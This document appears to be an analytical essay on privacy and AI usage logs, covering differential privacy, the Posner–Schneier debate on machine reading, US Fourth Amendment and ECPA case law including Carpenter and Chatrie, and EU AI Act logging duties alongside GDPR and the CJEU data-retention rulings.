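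Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on guessing what an attacker knows. Let D and D′ be two sets of conversations that differ in only one conversation, let M be the program that produces the summary, and let S be any set of possible summaries. In its basic form, the guarantee is:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Adding or removing the clerk's conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1. Programs achieve this by adding random noise to their counts.

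*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of the idea. The system groups conversations with a differentially private method, selects common keywords from each group with added noise, and has a model write the summary from those keywords instead of the conversations. In the paper's tests, this made it harder to tell whether a particular conversation was in the data than a pipeline modelled on Clio did, but some detail was lost.

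The guarantee can be weak for people who use AI every day. If it covers one conversation at a time, the bound for somebody with 100 conversations is e^(100ε), which is over 20,000 even when ε is 0.1. A provider can protect all of a person's conversations together, but it then has to add more noise or use fewer conversations. The noise is also meant to hide rare events, so ten dangerous sessions in a million would disappear from a properly private summary. These systems can therefore replace chat logs in much research on how people use AI, but they can't replace the alerts.

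### Whether software can invade privacy

The best-known defence of letting software alone read people's communications came from the US judge Richard Posner. In December 2005, shortly after the press revealed that the NSA had been intercepting communications without warrants, he argued in the *Washington Post* that collection and processing by machine can't invade privacy as such, because a computer is not a sentient being. He added that electronic sifting protects privacy, since it keeps most private data from reaching an intelligence officer.

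The second half of the argument is stronger than critics usually admit. In the example with a million sessions, almost 999,000 would never reach a reviewer. The clerk is better off with the software than with a team of people sampling conversations at random. On the access account, privacy is lost only when somebody takes in the information, so the unflagged sessions involve no loss of privacy.

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, replied to arguments of this kind in *Surveillance by Algorithm* (2014) by comparing a computer to a dog. People don't mind a dog watching them, because it can't remember the details or tell anyone. A computer may do both, and it makes decisions based on the data it processes. Someone who is told that the computer keeps no copy and alerts nobody has no way to confirm it. Confidential computing makes this less of a problem for the company that checks the attestation,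 but it does little for the clerk, because she still has to take her employer's word.

Schneier's point about decisions applies to the new schemes. OpenAI uses its signal to decide whether to take action against a customer, without reading the content. If the firm lost access because of the clerk's questions, she could be in serious trouble at work although no one had read them. A defender of Posner could answer that this is an injustice but not a loss of privacy, much as Macnish held that having to hide from a peeping Tom is a separate wrong. In Elliott and Soifer's terms, it harms her security even if it leaves privacy per se intact. The defender can keep the definition this way, but must also accept that people can be treated badly even when their privacy is respected.

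Labels are a bigger problem for the argument. With eight categories and four levels of severity, a signal has 32 possible values and so carries at most five bits of information, less than a computer ordinarily uses to store one letter. Yet the label "employee health, pregnancy" is enough to expose the clerk. Posner's claim covers processing that nobody learns from, but a person who reads an informative label has learned something. The label may also be wrong, leaving a colleague with a false belief about her and no transcript to check it against.

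On the control account, the clerk loses privacy earlier, when software compares her sessions, because she didn't choose the comparison and can't stop it. The customers who praise the new schemes for giving them control mean control by the firm. Donald McFarlane of the security company Xcape proposes in Global Security Mag that the law should treat information given to a provider like property left in somebody's care, which the holder may use only for the agreed purpose. That would help the firm against the provider, but it would help the clerk only if the law also treated the firm as a holder of her information.

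Control theorists who accepted Macnish's diary example would not side with her, because they say privacy is lost only when information flows to somebody. An unflagged session seems to resemble the closed diary, though the resemblance is imperfect because the software has read the whole session. Whether that reading counts as a loss of privacy depends on the distinction Register and colleagues draw between acquiring information and understanding it. The programs Posner had in mind searched for names and phone numbers. A current model can work out from the clerk's question that she is afraid of her manager's reaction, which looks much more like understanding, whether or not the model is conscious.

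Scanning could still be surveillance even if Posner was right about privacy. The software systematically and routinely examines what people write for the purpose of protection, which fits Lyon's definition unless attention requires a human. Scanning fits Marx's definition more easily, because an alert that identifies a transcript can connect a suspicion to an account. A provider can therefore defend the scan as justified and less intrusive than human review, but not as mere machine maintenance.

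How intrusive this kind of monitoring is depends heavily on what the software looks for. Software that has searched a million sessions for signs of cyberattacks can search them again for signs of union organising with far less work than a person would need. The employees would see no difference unless somebody acted on the results.

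## United States law on content, metadata and required records

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures only by government, so a company that chooses to run software that reads prompts for misuse is not carrying out a search under it. A private employer or AI company that reads the payroll clerk's prompts must instead comply with statutes, above all the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) of 1986. Courts and Congress have protected what people say more strongly than the records of when, where and with whom they said it. This distinction gives some legal support to defenders of content-free logs, but the Supreme Court has withdrawn part of that support since 2018.

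### From phone calls to phone locations

The police normally need a warrant to carry out a search. A judge grants one only if there is good reason to expect the search to find evidence and the request says precisely what the police will search. If what the police did was not a search, the Fourth Amendment offers no protection. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court's latest decision on the subject, traces how the definition of a search has changed.

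In *Katz v. United States* (1967), federal agents had recorded 18 minutes of a suspect's calls from a public phone booth. Courts had previously focused on whether officers trespassed on someone's property. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places", and that recording the calls was a search. Under the test that grew out of the case, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable.

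In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the government obtained a customer's cheques and deposit slips from his bank. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. It reasoned that he had voluntarily given them to the bank, whose staff saw them in the ordinary course of business, and had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on.

In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied this reasoning to the numbers a suspect dialled from a landline. He had given them to the phone company, so recording them was not a search. The Court also noted that the device recorded no speech, unlike the one in *Katz*. The words of a phone call therefore remained constitutionally protected. Lawyers call the rule in *Miller* and *Smith* the third-party doctrine.

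However, the doctrine doesn't really depend on the difference between content and metadata. A cheque shows who received the money, and someone who stores email with a provider has handed over the text of the messages. On a strict reading, the doctrine would have let the government read stored email without a warrant, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that reading in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). As Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) explain in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, the court held that customers keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored by a commercial provider, and that the government needs a warrant to get them. De Mello Barreto's *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (2025), an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, adds that the court found email too personal and confidential to treat like ordinary business records.

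*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended protection to records without words. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a suspect's location records from his phone carriers without a warrant. His phone created a record each time it connected to a nearby antenna, about 101 times a day, and each record placed him within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine because the records were far more revealing than dialled numbers or bank slips, and because people don't truly share them, since they can hardly live a normal life without a phone.

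### What *Chatrie* decided

*Chatrie* began with the robbery of a credit union in Virginia in May 2019. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres around that time. A Google feature called Location History recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google first supplied data on 19 users without naming them. The police narrowed these to nine, received two hours of their movements, and then asked for three names, one of which was Okello Chatrie's. The clerk's colleague narrowed 40 employees to one in much the same way, using a calendar instead of location records.

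On 29 June 2026 the Court held 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search. The government had argued that two hours of movements reveal little. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, replied that even a single visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can be private, and that the Fourth Amendment has never required a minimum amount of information. The police could also choose which two hours they wanted from a complete record of movements, so the two-hour limit did little to limit their power.

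The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share the data, since Location History was optional and only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on. The majority answered that Google had repeatedly pressed people to turn it on without telling them how much it recorded. The majority also reasoned that almost everything on a smartphone requires the user to switch something on, and that people do not give up their privacy from the government by doing ordinary things with a phone.

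The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid and whether prosecutors may use the evidence even if it was not, because the police relied on the warrant in good faith. Chatrie may therefore get no benefit from the Court's ruling in his favor.

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* mean that a record can have constitutional protection even if it contains no content. Omitting the text from an AI log therefore no longer settles the constitutional question. But neither ruling overturned *Miller* or *Smith*, so a court would have to decide which cases a usage log resembles more. A list of times and tools looks like the dialled numbers in *Smith*, despite the Stanford team's evidence of how much such numbers reveal. A year of somebody's AI sessions looks more like the location records, since it is detailed, builds up without the user thinking about it, and lets investigators examine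 past activity.

Kagan also compared Location History to a personal journal that people consult and edit, and grouped it with email and photographs. That description fits a chat history well but not usage metadata, which few users see. However, few users saw the antenna records in *Carpenter* either, and the Court still protected them.

The justices disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial" for anything people share through smartphone apps. He also asked why an hour or two of digital tracking is a search when an officer may follow the same man for just as long without a warrant. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, would have applied the doctrine because Chatrie had opted in. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant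 Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the decision casts serious doubt on the doctrine for digital information, possibly including search engine queries.

### Whether a prompt is content

ECPA defines the contents of a communication to include any information concerning its "substance, purport, or meaning". It extended the Wiretap Act, which restricts intercepting communications as they happen, and added the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars providers from disclosing the contents they hold, as Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains. Providers may give other records about a customer to anyone except a government body. To compel disclosure, the government needs anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the kind of information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

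These rules fit messages between people best. When the clerk types a question, the recipient is the provider's own system, so it isn't obvious that she has communicated with anybody. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that she has. A web browser also exchanges data with a company's computer, and courts have treated such exchanges as electronic communications for over 20 years. Courts have disagreed about which parts of these exchanges are content, but they have counted search queries and information typed into forms as content. By the same reasoning, both the clerk's prompt and the agent's answer are content.

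That argument is convincing, but no binding ruling on prompts has confirmed it. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no federal decision on whether people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories, and *Chatrie* did not involve chatbot histories. Investigators have tended to get warrants anyway. A federal agent who applied for a warrant directed at OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act's sections on content, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied a template.

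Without a ruling, much depends on company policy. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it hands over content, whereas the policy of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also mentions subpoenas and court orders. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) want Congress to require a warrant for all content, because the Act's text still lets the government demand some of it without one, even though *Warshak* held that this was unconstitutional.

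Two rulings from other areas of law are less favourable to users. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes a judge's decision in January 2026 to dismiss a trade secret claim because the user had voluntarily shared her ideas with OpenAI, which had no duty to keep them confidential. In February, in *United States v. Heppner*, another judge held that attorney-client privilege did not cover documents a defendant had made with a public AI tool, partly because the tool's privacy policy let the company collect and use what people entered. Neither case decided whether the police need a warrant. *Warshak* protects emails even when they aren't privileged, such as an email to a friend.

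ECPA's definition matters especially for derived signals because it covers information about a message's meaning as well as its words, so the label "employee health, pregnancy" seems to qualify. *Couture v. OpenAI* may test the point. According to Infobae's *Pensaste que hablabas a solas con la IA* (2026), a San Diego resident alleges that advertising trackers on ChatGPT's website sent Meta and Google the titles that ChatGPT gave to conversations, along with details that identified users. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports OpenAI's answer in August that she had consented through its terms of use and privacy policy. No ruling had appeared by early December.

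Some metadata may also be content. A web address can include the search terms someone typed, so an agent's run log that stores full addresses could hold content even if it stores no prompts. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* describes a suit filed on 27 November against the AI company Perplexity. The plaintiffs allege that its browser sent the company the full address of each page they visited, even after they had switched off access to their browsing history.

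### When providers may monitor

Even if prompts are content, ECPA gives providers considerable freedom to monitor them. De Mello Barreto lists exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business and the protection of a provider's rights and property. Providers may also alert the authorities if they reasonably believe someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. Under the Wiretap Act, a party to a communication may record it or let someone else do so, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. An AI provider that receives a prompt is arguably a party to the communication. Treating the provider as the recipient may therefore protect the clerk's words from the police while allowing the provider to read them.

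Recent rulings mostly concern AI that listens to conversations between people, and they conflict. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026), a patient sued in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois over software that transcribed and analysed her calls to a dental clinic. The court held that the software company, RingCentral, was acting in the ordinary course of its business because it sold AI analysis as part of its phone service and could not provide that service without listening. The court considered even the use of calls to improve RingCentral's algorithms incidental to the service.

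In August 2026 a federal court in California took a stricter view of Otter, whose AI notetaker joins online meetings. The plaintiffs alleged that Otter kept the recordings and trained its own models on them. According to National Law Review's *INVITED PARTICIPANT OR THIRD-PARTY EAVESDROPPER*, the court held that this made Otter a third-party eavesdropper under California's wiretapping law, rather than a tool of the meeting's host. It also let the federal wiretap claim proceed. But two months later a federal judge in California dismissed claims that Google had broken the state law by training AI on customers' calls to Home Depot, according to Eslinger's *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls* (2026).

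*Lisota* and the Otter case differ mainly over whether training a model is part of the service or something the company does for its own benefit. Scanning prompts for misuse is easier to defend because it protects the service, and ECPA probably allows it. A drawback of the reasoning in *Lisota* is that if a company's advertising helps define its ordinary business, the company can gain more freedom to listen by selling more analysis.

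### Duties to keep, report and search

The law also differs if a government requires AI companies to monitor people. It could require them to keep records, report what they find, or search.

The main precedent for keeping records is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which required banks to record their customers' identities and transactions and to report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). De Mello Barreto identifies three considerations that persuaded the Court: the government needed legal process to get the records, the Act covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records were clearly useful for law enforcement. The first offered less protection than it seemed to, because the Court held two years later in *Miller* that customers had no Fourth Amendment interest in their bank records. The government could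 therefore get them with a subpoena, without showing a judge probable cause.

The law on child sexual abuse material is the model for reporting. Online services must report any they detect to a national clearinghouse, but they don't have to look for it. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that this duty turns a company's own searches into government searches. It reasoned that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because companies may choose not to search. Rosenow also sued Yahoo and Facebook for investigating his accounts and disclosing his private communications to federal agencies. The judge paused that suit in 2021 until Rosenow's criminal appeal was over, according to *Rosenow v. Facebook, Inc* (S.D. Cal. 2025).

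California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required AI developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it. De Mello Barreto points out that under such laws, a company that has to report whatever it finds may stop looking, or may encrypt its service so that it can't look.

A duty to search is the hardest to reconcile with the Fourth Amendment, which also covers private companies acting as the government's agents. Gorsuch applied this rule in *Chatrie*, reasoning that the government itself carried out a search when it compelled Google to look through Chatrie's data. Anthropic and OpenAI now scan prompts by choice. If Congress required this scanning, it could become a government search, and the government would have to justify searching millions of people's prompts without a warrant.

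Reilly's register would raise few of these problems, even if the law required every firm to keep one. Firms would only have to keep records, and the records would describe AI systems.

### *Carpenter* applied to AI conversations

De Mello Barreto asks whether the banking and reporting precedents could support a law against catastrophic misuse of AI, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. AI conversations can expose intimate thoughts and relationships in a way that bank records don't, so *Shultz* may not be enough. The analysis therefore applies three factors that courts have taken from *Carpenter*:

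1. *How revealing the information is.* Location records let an observer infer a person's relationships, whereas people tell a chatbot about them directly.
2. *How deep and broad it is.* ChatGPT gained 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. By March 2026, Pfefferkorn could write that more than a tenth of the world's population used it every week.
3. *Whether collection is inescapable and automatic.* De Mello Barreto considers this the weakest argument for protection, because people consciously decide to type a prompt. It could become stronger as AI becomes a standard part of work.

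*Chatrie*, decided 15 months after this analysis, strengthens the third argument. Google's users had also made a choice, but the majority refused to treat that choice as permission for the government to look. The clerk may have even less choice if her firm expects its staff to use the assistant.

If courts do apply *Carpenter* in this way, de Mello Barreto thinks that blanket monitoring might be unconstitutional, and suggests what a more limited law could include:

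- software that scans only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse;
- a ban on handing over unflagged conversations in bulk;
- deletion after a fixed period, unless a warrant preserves the data;
- a ban on using the data for any other purpose, even if it reveals another crime;
- independent boards that watch for any widening of the monitoring;
- a right to sue for people whose data somebody improperly accesses or shares.

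The ban on other uses and the right to sue would be valuable, because under the voluntary schemes the company largely decides what its software looks for. But the first safeguard creates a legal problem. A law that makes companies scan every prompt imposes a duty to search, however few dangers it lists, and *Rosenow* upheld the reporting law because companies could choose not to search. The safeguards, which de Mello Barreto offers as speculation, might persuade a court that the search was reasonable, but it would still be a search.

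### The objection to compulsory archives

Civil-liberties groups want courts to treat AI chats like diaries. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that the government must get a warrant to read the chats, and that without privacy people would hesitate to use AI to learn, express themselves or seek help. Supporters of compulsory records could accept a warrant requirement and still want the law to make companies keep every conversation.

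A more fundamental objection is to keeping the records at all. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *The Surveillance State*, written after a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, argues that forcing a company to keep what it would otherwise delete at a user's request is a seizure, even before anyone reads it. It adds that the state cannot make a company hold people's records and then claim that they have no privacy in records a company holds. Bank customers were in roughly this position after *Shultz* and *Miller*.

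A seizure of property requires meaningful interference with somebody's possession of it, so the argument depends on whether people's chats belong to them. Gorsuch's opinion in *Chatrie* supports the argument. He considered Location History to be Chatrie's property partly because Chatrie could edit it, delete it and keep others out. A duty to retain chats takes away the power to delete them. OpenAI's terms also gave the plaintiff in *Trinidad* ownership of her outputs, though her trade secret claim still failed. But no other justice joined Gorsuch's opinion, and *Shultz* is still good law.

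The practical argument for the objection is stronger than the legal one. A warrant limits what the police can take on one occasion, but the archive remains for the next request, and a later legislature could weaken the rules for opening it. Google dealt with this by moving Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025, and it says it can no longer answer requests like the one in *Chatrie*. Doing the same with AI conversations would protect the clerk but make incidents harder to investigate. The objection is therefore persuasive against a duty to keep everyone's prompts, but weak against a duty to record which model a firm was using.

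### The five kinds of record

The table covers situations where a government agency wants records about the clerk from her employer or its AI provider. "Unsettled" means that both sides have a serious argument and no controlling decision exists.

| Kind of record | Does the Fourth Amendment protect the clerk? | Is it "contents" under ECPA? | Could a law require companies to keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
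| Governance event | Almost certainly not, since it is about the firm's system | No | Probably |
| Run event | Unsettled; more likely if the events form a detailed history of her work | Usually not; unsettled if an entry includes search terms | Probably, for specific risky actions; unsettled for everything an agent does |
| Usage metadata | Unsettled; *Smith* is against her, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* are for her | Usually not | Unsettled for a detailed record of everyone |
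| Derived signal | Unsettled, with a strong case if it reveals what she wrote | Unsettled, but probably if it describes her message | Unsettled; a law that makes companies produce the signal is a duty to search |
| Content | Probably, under *Warshak* and the reasoning of *Chatrie*; unsettled for prompts | Probably; unsettled for prompts | Unsettled; *Shultz* supports it, *Carpenter* weakens that support |

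## European law: logging duties and personal data

American law mostly governs who may obtain a record once it exists. European Union (EU) law applies earlier, when a company creates the record. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, will require companies to keep logs of certain systems, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what those logs may hold about people. The GDPR covers metadata as well as content.

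### What the AI Act requires

The logging duties cover only "high-risk" systems. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, these include AI used in employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and biometrics. The payroll clerk's assistant is probably not high-risk while it only explains the leave policy, but that could change if the firm let it decide leave requests or score employees' reliability.

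The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people notice when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it both after its release and in daily use. This general rule mentions neither prompts nor users. For many systems, it would probably be enough to log version changes and run events such as tool calls and errors. But the rule doesn't exclude logging content. After a case like EchoLeak, which was caused by an instruction hidden in an email, a provider could argue that it can't identify the risk without the text.

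Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a street camera with a list of wanted people. Those logs must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The third item is content. *Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of the provision, gives the Act's definition of input data as the data from which a system produces its output. In face recognition, that would normally include the picture of the face. The required minimum covers only matches, so the operator doesn't have to keep a picture of everyone who walked past. A person the system wrongly matched will be in the log, but may also need the picture to prove the mistake.

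Two further articles determine who keeps the logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* contains the rule for deployers. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. If a customer stores the logs in its own cloud account, as in Anthropic's newer scheme, more of this duty would presumably fall on the customer.

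| Provision | Who has the duty | Kinds of record |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12, general rule | Provider, which must build in the logging | Run events and some version changes; content only if the purposes require it |
| Article 12, remote biometric identification | Provider | Usage metadata (times), run events (database, reviewers) and content (matched input) |
| Article 19 | Provider, for logs it controls | Whatever the system logs under Article 12 |
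| Article 26(6) | Deployer, for logs it controls | Whatever the system logs automatically |

None of these provisions explicitly requires derived signals. They also do not require most governance events, because a system does not automatically record decisions such as a manager's approval of it. The Act's nearest equivalent to Reilly's register is a separate EU database of high-risk systems. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from it.

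Read literally, Article 26(6) covers every log that a high-risk system generates automatically, so an employer that turns on prompt recording might have to keep the prompts for six months. The exception for data protection law may prevent this, but the GDPR sets no fixed period to replace the six months.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most of the systems mentioned so far, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and medical devices.

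Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private firm could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2027 and use it unchanged for years without any duty under the AI Act to keep its logs.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The main international standard for AI system logging is ISO/IEC 24970. National bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), and *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that it had reached its final draft by June. In its own *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN now refers to the standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but lists the European version as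 a final draft. The ISO/IEC (2025) catalogue entry gives the European version's publication date as 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first logging duties begin.

A second standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was written specifically for the AI Act. It is further behind, and was published as a draft for comment in May. It takes its general approach from the international standard and adds requirements on choosing which events to log, continually reassessing that choice, storing the logs and protecting privacy. It also has a section for each of the four items in the biometric list. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* notes that the draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as in its performance, from changes outside it, such as in its users. Logs of outside changes could easily start to describe people.

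These documents may matter more than the wording of Article 12. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers, so most companies will probably log what it recommends.

### Why "it is only metadata" settles little

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It makes no exception for metadata, and its examples of identifiers include identification numbers, location data and online identifiers. A line in a log is therefore personal data if it relates to a person whom somebody could identify.

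Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. The clerk's usage metadata relates to her through its content, because it records what she did. Even a chart of the assistant's hourly workload could relate to her through its purpose, if her manager used it to check when she was working. Information can also relate to two people at once. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script related to both of them. By the same reasoning, a log entry showing that a supervisor approved an agent's access to the clerk's leave record would relate to both the supervisor and the clerk.

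Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that the company or somebody else is reasonably likely to use, considering the cost, the time and the available technology. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court held that a website operator could hold personal data when it stored a visitor's internet address, even though only the visitor's internet provider knew the name, because the operator had a legal way to obtain the missing information. In *OC v Commission* (2024), the Court examined whether readers could identify an unnamed person in a press release by combining its statements with information on the internet. The colleague who identified the clerk from a staff list and a shared calendar needed far less effort than those readers would.

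Metadata can also count as health data, which is among the types of data the GDPR protects most. Companies may process it only under a specific exception, such as explicit consent or certain duties under employment law. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when it is only probable that the customer will take them. A court might not apply this reasoning to the clerk, since handling other people's leave is part of her job. But a log entry for a tool that employees use only to arrange their own sick leave would be hard to distinguish from the pharmacy orders.

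### Four limits on a log

A firm can lawfully keep a log that contains personal data, but it needs a legal basis, which may be a duty under another law or a legitimate interest that the employees' interests don't outweigh. It must also follow the GDPR's principles, several of which directly affect the design of a log.

The first, purpose limitation, requires a firm to state specific purposes when it collects data and forbids it from later using the data in a way that is incompatible with them. If the clerk's employer records tool calls to find faults, repairing the leave tool is plainly within that purpose. The employer probably can't use the same records to decide who has been slow that month, because the link between the two purposes is weak and the consequences for employees are serious. A new use can still be allowed if the person consents to it or a law authorises it. The regulation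 that postponed the logging duties applies the same idea to the EU's AI Office, which may use information from its investigations only for the purposes of the AI Act.

Data minimisation requires a firm to record no more than its purpose needs, which does not always mean choosing metadata over content. A firm counting how often the leave tool fails doesn't need even the user's email address, but a firm checking whether somebody hid an instruction in the leave policy may need the text. The principle could change what is logged under Kainan and Hershman's design, which includes full logs of prompts and replies as well as an accountable owner for each finished piece of work, named by login or email address. A company could fairly easily justify recording the owner's name for software that goes to customers. It would be much harder to justify keeping every prompt from every session, since most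 never cause a problem.

Under a third principle, a firm may keep data in a form that identifies people only as long as its purpose requires. The AI Act's six-month duty would give the firm a good reason to keep the required logs for that long, but not for five years. If the assistant isn't high-risk, the six-month duty doesn't apply, and the firm has to justify the whole period itself. The AI Office can also order a company to retain any data the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. This power covers systems where the same company, or group of companies, developed both the general-purpose model and the product built on it, which would include many popular chatbots. Such an order could be hard to reconcile with a promise of zero data retention.

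Employees can invoke the right to erasure themselves. The clerk can ask the firm to delete her prompt of 6 October if, for example, the firm no longer needs it or had no legal basis for keeping it. The firm can refuse while a law requires it to keep the record, or while it needs the record for a legal claim. Signing the log complicates erasure. In Kainan and Hershman's design, changing a signed record makes its verification fail, although the signature doesn't prevent deletion of the whole record. If the firm deleted the clerk's session log, the signed summary would still contain the owner's email address and a digest of the deleted log.

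Reilly's register avoids most of this by excluding personal data in readable form, but it leaves open whether deleting a value while keeping its commitment satisfies a duty to erase. Under the identifiability test, the answer should depend on who still has the salt. If every copy is gone and nobody can connect the commitment to a person, the commitment is probably anonymous. An auditor who kept the value and its salt could still match them to the published commitment, so the data would not be anonymous to that auditor. The GDPR generally requires the firm to tell recipients, including the auditor, about an erasure.

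### The rulings on communications metadata

The Court of Justice has repeatedly ruled on whether governments can make companies keep metadata about everyone. Its main cases concern phone and internet companies, and it has not yet applied them to AI logs, but they are still the best guide to how it would treat a law requiring AI companies to record all use.

The first was *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), in which the Court struck down an EU directive that required phone and internet companies to keep data on who contacted whom, when and from where for six months to two years, so that the authorities could investigate serious crime. The directive excluded the content of messages, but the Court reasoned that the data, taken together, could still reveal people's habits, movements and relationships, and that keeping it was likely to make them feel under constant surveillance. The directive also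 covered practically everybody, including people with no connection to crime, and did not adequately limit who could see the data.

However, the Court accepted that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact because it gave the authorities no knowledge of what people had said. Defenders of content-free logs can fairly cite this passage to show that collecting metadata is a lesser intrusion, but the Court still considered the intrusion serious enough to invalidate the law.

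Some countries kept similar laws. In Sweden, the telecoms company Tele2 stopped retaining the data after the first ruling, and the regulator ordered it to start again. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), which also dealt with a British law, the Court held that EU law forbids general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data for fighting crime, but allows retention aimed at particular groups, places or periods if the crime is serious. It also said that a profile built from metadata is "no less sensitive" than the content of communications. The Stanford team reached a similar conclusion from its volunteers' phone records.

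The Court made several exceptions in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a group of cases from France and Belgium. A state facing a genuine and serious threat to national security may order general retention for a limited time, under independent review. To fight serious crime, it may also require companies to keep everyone's internet addresses for a limited period. The Court treated automated analysis of all users' traffic as a serious interference in itself, and allowed it only against equally serious threats to national security. This counts against Posner's view that processing by machine can't invade privacy, at least when the state compels the processing.

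A second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, in April 2024, relaxed the rules further. It concerned Hadopi, a French authority that sent warnings to people suspected of sharing copyrighted files. Copyright holders gave Hadopi the internet addresses involved, and internet companies supplied the subscribers' names. The Court held that a state may require companies to retain all users' internet addresses to fight any crime, not only serious crime, if the companies keep the addresses strictly separate from other data so that nobody can draw precise conclusions about a person's private life. Officials could then match an address to a name without asking a judge first, but they would need prior independent approval once repeated matches could reveal more about the subscriber, such as the kinds of films they watched.

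Critics of metadata retention saw this as a retreat, and for internet addresses it was. But the Court distinguished a record that only identifies whose connection was used from linked records that show how a person lives, so it did not treat all metadata as harmless. The same distinction applies to AI logs. A law requiring companies to keep a list of account numbers, stored separately from all other data, would have a reasonable chance of surviving. If the law also required them to link each account to the user's times, tools and conversation lengths, it would look much more like the directive the Court struck down in 2014.

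The AI Act's logging duties seem fairly safe from this kind of challenge. They share the directive's six-month minimum, but they cover particular systems, exist to check those systems, and are subject to data protection law. The biometric rule is the most open to challenge because it requires companies to keep pictures of people, although only after a match.

### The same record in different hands

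Firms often replace names with codes before they share a log. Data protection lawyers call this pseudonymisation if someone separately keeps the information needed to reverse it. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), a case that involved an audit trail, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained when such data is personal for the recipient.

The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, arranged the sale of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to Banco Santander in 2017. It later invited Banco Popular's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people and sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random code in place of the author's name. The codes let the board prove later that it had considered every comment, and only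 the board could link a code to an author. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

The Court held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient that can neither undo the coding nor identify people in another way, for instance by comparing the data with other sources. It rejected the argument of the EU's data protection supervisor that coded data is always personal data if a key exists somewhere. For the board, which had the key, the comments remained personal data. If the recipient passes the data on to someone who can identify the people who wrote the comments, the data counts as personal for that transfer and for whatever the new recipient does with it.

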